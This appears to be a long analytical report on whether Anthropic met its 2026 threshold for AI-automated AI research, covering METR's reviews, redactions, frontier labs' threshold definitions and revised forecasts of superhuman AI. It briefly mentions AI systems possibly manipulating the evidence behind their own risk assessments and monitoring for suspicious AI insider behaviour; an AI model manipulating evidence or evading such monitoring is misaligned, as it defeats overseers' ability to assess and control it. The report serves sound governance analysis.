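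The March figure of 4 and the October figure of 12 come from polls too different to show a tripling in seven months. The October figure is an average of informal votes about a different model, and a few very large answers can pull an average far above the median. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and gave its results little weight, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

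Employees may be right about their own work but wrong about the company's progress. Ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may then have to wait for chips to run on. Anthropic's data on coding sessions have a related weakness, because another copy of Claude decided what counted as success. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent.

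Selective disclosure causes a different problem, because published figures can be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR compared this with a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public statement was arguably true, but a government deciding when to act would want to know that the estimate was roughly two.

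Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is credible, since a method that speeds up one laboratory would probably speed up another, but Anthropic could also give it for removing information that was merely embarrassing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

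METR's judgement deserves some weight even without the evidence, partly because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But METR depends on companies for access and says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether it gets access again. It also says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

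The redacted material includes METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, as well as details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts for later models. With the estimates, Cotra would not have had to guess how much faster the algorithms were improving. The details of the bottlenecks might have helped Davidson judge how much progress extra labour can produce before chips run short.

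## Attempts to define the threshold in advance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how much AI would have to contribute to AI research before the company takes extra precautions. Deciding this early makes sense because a company will find reasons to carry on once it and its rivals already rely on AI for much of their research. Setting the threshold beforehand also lets employees and outsiders hold the company to it.

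Experts disagree about how dangerous automated AI research would be. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, some observers fear that automated research would accelerate AI and weaken people's ability to understand and control it. Others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two more specific reasons for concern. Faster AI research could bring on every other danger the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, in quick succession. By then, AI systems might also be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The second reason is a good argument for an early threshold, since a company that waits too long may have to rely on its AI systems to assess their own safety.

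### Three companies' definitions

The table compares Anthropic's wording of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | What counts as reaching it | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Progress without significant help from AI | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, with outside review |
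| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
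| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The team's present cost | Stronger security still, and a safety review |

All three companies have fairly similar levels for AI that can do the whole job, but their levels for faster progress are much further apart. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain in all. A year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold gain, and a year at five times that rate, which is OpenAI's figure, would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold. OpenAI could therefore be well past Anthropic's line and still far short of its own "Critical" level, which carries a much harsher consequence. Google DeepMind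 gives no number, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the company had crossed its line.

Anthropic also warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, if computing power still triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, instead of three times, to double progress.

None of these lines marks the self-sustaining threshold, because progress can be fast without sustaining itself. Anthropic comes closest, because it also requires that the trend, if it continues, seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. This condition is the hardest to check because, as Ord argues, measurements over a limited period can't show what kind of growth is under way.

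### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, and not to resume until the company could be sure the AI was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy similarly argues that if the more careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

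One employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the change to upset some people but said that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. That is true, but it is an odd defence of the change, because if the old promise was weaker than it looked, the new plans may be too.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once models can automate research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive, can misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

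Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. If it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It is unlikely to have that evidence while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar ability. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but leaves that decision to itself.

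### February: a survey of sixteen people

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, let alone automate research completely. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

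METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer respondents could choose was a chance below 50 per cent. If every respondent had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model fell short.

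Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that the company pressed them hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it was likely to correct errors in only one direction. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

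METR's more important criticism was that even a perfect survey would have shown only that AI could not do the whole job. Progress could be dramatically faster without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction. A company that watched only for the last human researcher to become unnecessary would miss this acceleration.

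METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But evidence from public use arrives after release, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model or let staff use it. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different research inputs.

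### July to November: from below the line to past it

The February policy mentioned AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic (2026) clarified that language in April. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, a doubling counts if Anthropic observes it or expects it. The new pace must be twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Finally, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

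Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. It put the company below that threshold as of 15 July, though SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was fairly sure that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed AI was a key reason it continued.

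After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called an "early warning threshold", but did not call this likely. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

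Tests of new models didn't settle the question. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 partly to see whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any company threshold. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, though it wasn't certain. Such tests can show whether a model could replace researchers, but the pace of progress depends on the whole company, including its unreleased models.

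A US company must file a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic, which was planning a share sale, warned in the first version of its statement on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already.

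On 10 November, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card released with Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

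Anthropic's wording changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in only eight days. Its research can hardly have changed much in that time, so the date of the announcement shows when the company decided the threshold had been met. If the threshold has been crossed, that could have happened months earlier.

### What changed once Anthropic had met the threshold

Little changed immediately, at least in public. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The current policy doesn't require a pause at this level.

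Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The company gives its reason in the share filing, warning that it could lose sight of processes that no person or group could then easily understand or control. It also plans ambitious research on security and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around the models' safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined.

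Some of this work began long before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, for example. Starting early is sensible because safeguards can take months to build, but it also makes it harder to tell what difference the threshold made.

Outside review is the clearest obligation. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. It asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But that threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, while some of its consequences apply to individual models. Because the November determination rests on a trend and on future models, Anthropic could argue that none of its present models qualifies.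 A stricter reader could answer that the company has met the threshold, so the protections should apply now.

### Why the crossing is so hard to date

Choosing the baseline is part of the difficulty. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, which it estimated at about 35-fold a year. The 81-fold year in its current example is twice as fast as a ninefold year, but only about 1.2 times as fast as a 35-fold one. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. METR's finding that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025 raises the same problem. Requiring the baseline to be the fastest earlier period protects well against this, if the company can agree on when AI began to contribute significantly.

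Anthropic's other baseline, the rate it would expect today without significant help from AI, is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe it. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guesses, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual pace is then only 1.67 times the pace without AI. The next table repeats this calculation for the range of speeds that METR would not have found surprising.

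| Pace compared with the past | AI caused all of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be double what it would have been without AI. If AI caused only half, no increase would be large enough. Read strictly, METR's central estimates in October probably did not meet Anthropic's definition, even though the pace had doubled. Cotra's summary of the rule compares the present with the fastest earlier progress, and by that standard her conclusion is reasonable. The difference between these readings may be one reason people who largely agreed about the facts disagreed about the threshold.

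Measurement adds further delay. Suppose a company's capabilities index had been rising by 10 points a year and the pace then doubled. Three months later, the index would be only 2.5 points above its old path. If each model's score could be wrong by two points, few analysts would risk announcing a change that early. After a year, the gap would be 10 points and hard to miss. METR calculated the indicator at 1.97, which is too close to 2 for any of these methods to distinguish. Estimates from Anthropic's index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the index could not have settled whether the true figure was above or below 2 in July.

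By the time a benchmark shows that models are improving faster, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waited for proof would act at least one generation late. Allowing for expected progress is meant to prevent this delay, and it is the most useful part of the definition. But the policy doesn't limit how far ahead the expected doubling may lie. If two companies both expected a doubling in three years, one could say that it had already met the threshold and the other that it had years to go. As Zinner notes, the November filing doesn't identify the models behind the forecast, or give the size and date of the expected speedup.

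Outsiders can't fill in these gaps. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic did not let it describe. Most readers have to take the November determination on trust, whereas at least one outside evaluator could examine and recalculate the data disputed in August. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged the redactions left people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

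Finally, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who carries out the policy, give final approval to each risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The trust can ask for an outside review, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) notes that it had not done so for the August report. Large sums depend on Anthropic's continued growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing power. This gives Anthropic a strong motive to avoid being required to slow down. The present policy weakens the motive to deny a crossing, but only because it requires so much less than the old one that admitting a crossing has few consequences.

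### What a rough line can still do

Because of these faults, a threshold cannot identify the exact day on which AI research becomes dangerous, but even a rough one can oblige a company to say where it stands and why. Without one, Anthropic could have described its progress as "significantly faster" for the whole of 2026. Because its policy contained a number, it had to claim in August that it was below 2. METR could then test the claim against the company's own records, and both the disagreement and the later reversal became public.

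The debate also improved over the year. In February Anthropic's case rested on 16 people's opinions about whether AI could do a junior researcher's job. By the summer the dispute was about measured rates of progress, how much of the increase came from AI, and whether a forecast should count. METR had identified specific faults for the company to correct, which it could not have done if Anthropic had made only a general promise to be careful.

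It is less clear how much credit the safety policy deserves. The frankest statements of the autumn came in the share filing, where US law makes a company liable for misleading investors. Anthropic might have been slower to admit that it had missed an earlier acceleration if its own policy had been the only thing requiring it to. But the filing could refer to a threshold only because the company had already defined one, so the policy and the law probably worked together. Investors now learn of a crossing because the law protects them, but the policy gives the public no comparable protection.

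Critics can fairly object that a company that announces it has crossed a dangerous line and then carries on has warned people without making them any safer. This criticism applies most strongly to the consequences of crossing the line, which Anthropic weakened in February, and less to having a line at all. OpenAI's "Critical" level shows that a company can tie a halt to a measured rate of progress, although a halt that begins only after a fivefold speedup has lasted several months would come very late.

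Setting several thresholds would make the exact position of each one less important. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions. For example, a company could bring in outside reviewers when a speedup of 1.5 became plausible and, at 2, require convincing evidence of safety before continuing. An error of a few months would then delay only one step of the response.

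For thresholds of this kind to work, outsiders would need regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The figures on computing power will be an early test of this plan, because Anthropic withdrew from METR's earlier check of how it divides that power.

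## Forecasts of when AI surpasses humans, and how far they disagree

Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold based partly on what it expected of future models. Outside forecasters make similar predictions with less information. Their 2026 forecasts of when AI would surpass people ranged from 2027 to 2050, partly because they were predicting different things.

### What "surpassing humans" can mean

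The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. The nearest is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to research. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher if it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could pass both tests and still do better work with people and AI together.

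The group's next milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, concerns AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is lower than a top expert's, but requiring it in "every" occupation is much stricter than requiring it in "virtually all". If there were 200 such occupations and AI had an independent 99 per cent chance of reaching the standard in each by some date, the chance of it reaching the standard in all 200 by then would be only 13 per cent, although it would almost certainly have done so in virtually all of them.

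### Later, then earlier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered that year the most likely, but his median was already 2028. The most likely year can come before the median if the forecaster thinks AI might also take much longer. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this mistake and listed the medians given by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The table shows their dates for AI that matches top experts. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

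| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Forecast dates moved later in 2025 because progress was good but not spectacular. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments that the best models might reach a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours by that August. Horizons did grow faster than before, doubling about every 135 days instead of 185, but there was no very large jump. Lifland also corrected errors in his model and accounted for evidence that AI could slow developers down. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding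 three to five years later than the group's earlier model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because time horizons had kept growing quickly. Part of the change was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

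Others changed their minds in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date in 2025, whereas everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Moving together does not prove that they were following one another, since they were all reading the same results, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than their number suggests.

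### August's forecasts

By August the AI Futures Project had three ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. A simple version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table varies these inputs within the range of the evidence the authors discuss.

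| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of a range METR measured, probably too low) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (reported by Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The date moves by two years, mostly because people disagree about how much AI was already helping.

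Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the inputs for each method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. Their final forecasts differed widely, although they shared a model and data. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They were 90 per cent sure it would arrive by 2030, 2050 and 2070 respectively.

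### The November update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed their forecasts more than anything else had. Its central estimates imply that AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

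They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that each capabilities index point adds | July to December 2027 |
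| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match an AI contribution of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup as AI takes over more research, so in that respect their dates err on the late side. But the methods are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic and its employees gave about their own work. If those numbers are too high, most of the dates are too early.

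The February date comes from a full model of AI progress, which the group runs many times with different inputs. The group discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. In a typical remaining run, AI already chose experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's October tests, in which the best models had trouble turning research ideas into workable experiments. When the group also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

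Very few of the model's runs can have matched at first. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three sets in August, the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Keeping only the runs that match assumes that the model was right and only its inputs were wrong, but a miss this large should also reduce trust in the model itself. If a forecaster was 80 per cent confident in the model, and otherwise believed in a rival that gave the same result a 20 per cent chance, the result should lower that confidence to about 44 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion.

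The update also depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide range. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, the level the authors had assumed for May, and there would be much less reason to move the dates.

The size of the surprise is still informative, because the group had been tracking this quantity closely. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable indicators was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts objected, fairly at the time, that this average depended largely on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's effect on research productivity was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. By November, if METR's estimate is right, the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

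### Christiano's forecast

In an interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. His main reason was that companies are increasingly automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

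Christiano's forecast still fits his picture of a ramp. In his old illustration, the productivity of AI research doubles, then doubles again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings fit within a year of the first. His forecast follows the same path, starting from a doubling in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the forecast is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

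His economic test is harder to reconcile with the forecast. It defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in any single year. Growth was still ordinary in late 2026, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). Ajeya Cotra had anticipated these revisions on 6 November, writing that METR's findings, taken at face value, pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

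### Replies to the November update

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change in forecasts but worried that some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complained that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their pace. His point applies to anyone who already trusted the companies, but the new evidence was that outsiders had examined one company's records and largely agreed with that company.

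The AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed more strongly. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely.

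Some objections came from people who use AI at work. After Dwarkesh Patel published an essay explaining why he expects superintelligence by 2030, one reader replied that he used AI every day and saw no sign of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees, since he has long argued that models are less productive because they cannot learn on the job as people do. However, a model that does office work poorly can still speed up AI research, where many results are easy to check. The reader's experience is therefore better evidence against early automation of every job than against an early Superhuman AI Researcher.

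### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Others qualified by doing well on a public forecasting site.

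In April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, the panel answered the question about every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. The median superforecaster gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who holds both of the superforecasters' median views would therefore give the milestone a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2047, and would not give it an even chance until some later date.

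The same panel expected fast progress on software. Its median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. If that horizon then doubled every seven months, the long-run rate for 50 per cent horizons, it would grow from eight hours to a working year in under five years, by the early 2030s. The superforecasters' answer of 2047 therefore implies either that this trend will slow sharply or that AI will still be far from mastering every other occupation when it can do long software projects.

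### How wording changes the answer

In its first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as a probability. But an expert who was certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance that all 100 would. The first expert might be sure that progress would not be rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The question also had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, so experts who expected that had to pick a description they thought was too fast.

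Assumptions about policy matter as much. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, and its authors had been making different assumptions. The group then chose to assume the fastest possible development. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, but sees a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is then 45 per cent, so the same forecaster could call the milestone likely or unlikely, depending on whether the forecast accounts for a slowdown.

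### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

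The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

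Todd attributes part of the error to forecasters misjudging exponential growth. If a benchmark score grows exponentially at first, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two over the next period will guess too low.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the optimists a much worse record. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, the only one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code that year. Five predictions chosen for the attention they attracted are a poor sample, and Amodei's error was mostly in the timing, since AI was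 writing over 80 per cent of the code at his company by May 2026.

Forecasters have underestimated AI mainly on benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This record is a good reason to distrust late dates for an Automated Coder. It is only a weak reason to distrust the 2050 date for every occupation, because that milestone depends on the jobs where AI is weakest, and nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of it.

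### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of these comparisons help separate the effects of the milestone, the available evidence and the assumed strength of self-improvement. Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by at least a year between August and November. The milestone stayed the same, so nearly all of that shift came from new evidence and his interpretation of it. The panel answered in the spring, before that evidence was available. If its members had read METR's report, their dates might well have been earlier, though probably not by twenty years.

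Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same milestone and had the same public evidence. Most of the gap between 20 per cent and more than 50 per cent must therefore come from how they interpret that evidence, including how strongly they expect AI research to speed itself up. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute had tried to isolate this kind of disagreement in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. They gave all participants the same hypothetical test results and asked how much AI progress would then accelerate.

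The assumed strength of self-improvement also determines how much the choice of milestone matters. If AI that can do research soon produces AI that can do everything else, all the milestones arrive close together. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about a year apart, and Lifland's were three years apart. The median superforecaster put nineteen years between AI that can do eight-hour software tasks and AI that can do every non-physical occupation.

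## Why an uncertain date makes preparation harder

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will surpass people range from 2027 to 2050. A range this wide does harm even if its middle turns out to be right, because many safeguards take years to build and protect nobody until they are finished.

Suppose that a safeguard takes three years to build. If everyone knows that dangerous AI is four years away, the builders can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that dangerous AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving in year 1, a 50 per cent chance in year 4 and a 25 per cent chance in year 12, so that the median is still four years.

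| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Dangerous AI in year 1 (25%) | In year 4 (50%) | In year 12 (25%) | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 3 | Late | In time | In time | 25% |
| In one year | Year 4 | Late | Just in time | In time | 25% |
| In two years | Year 5 | Late | Late | In time | 75% |

Because the possible dates are spread out, even people who start today have a one in four chance of being late, and planning can't remove that risk. The spread also makes delay easier to defend. If everybody knew the date, a two-year wait would guarantee failure and nobody could justify it. With the spread, the same wait works out one time in four, so anyone who would rather not spend the money can point to the twelve-year case. And if dangerous AI is twelve years off, the people who hurried will probably have built something worse than they could have with more time.

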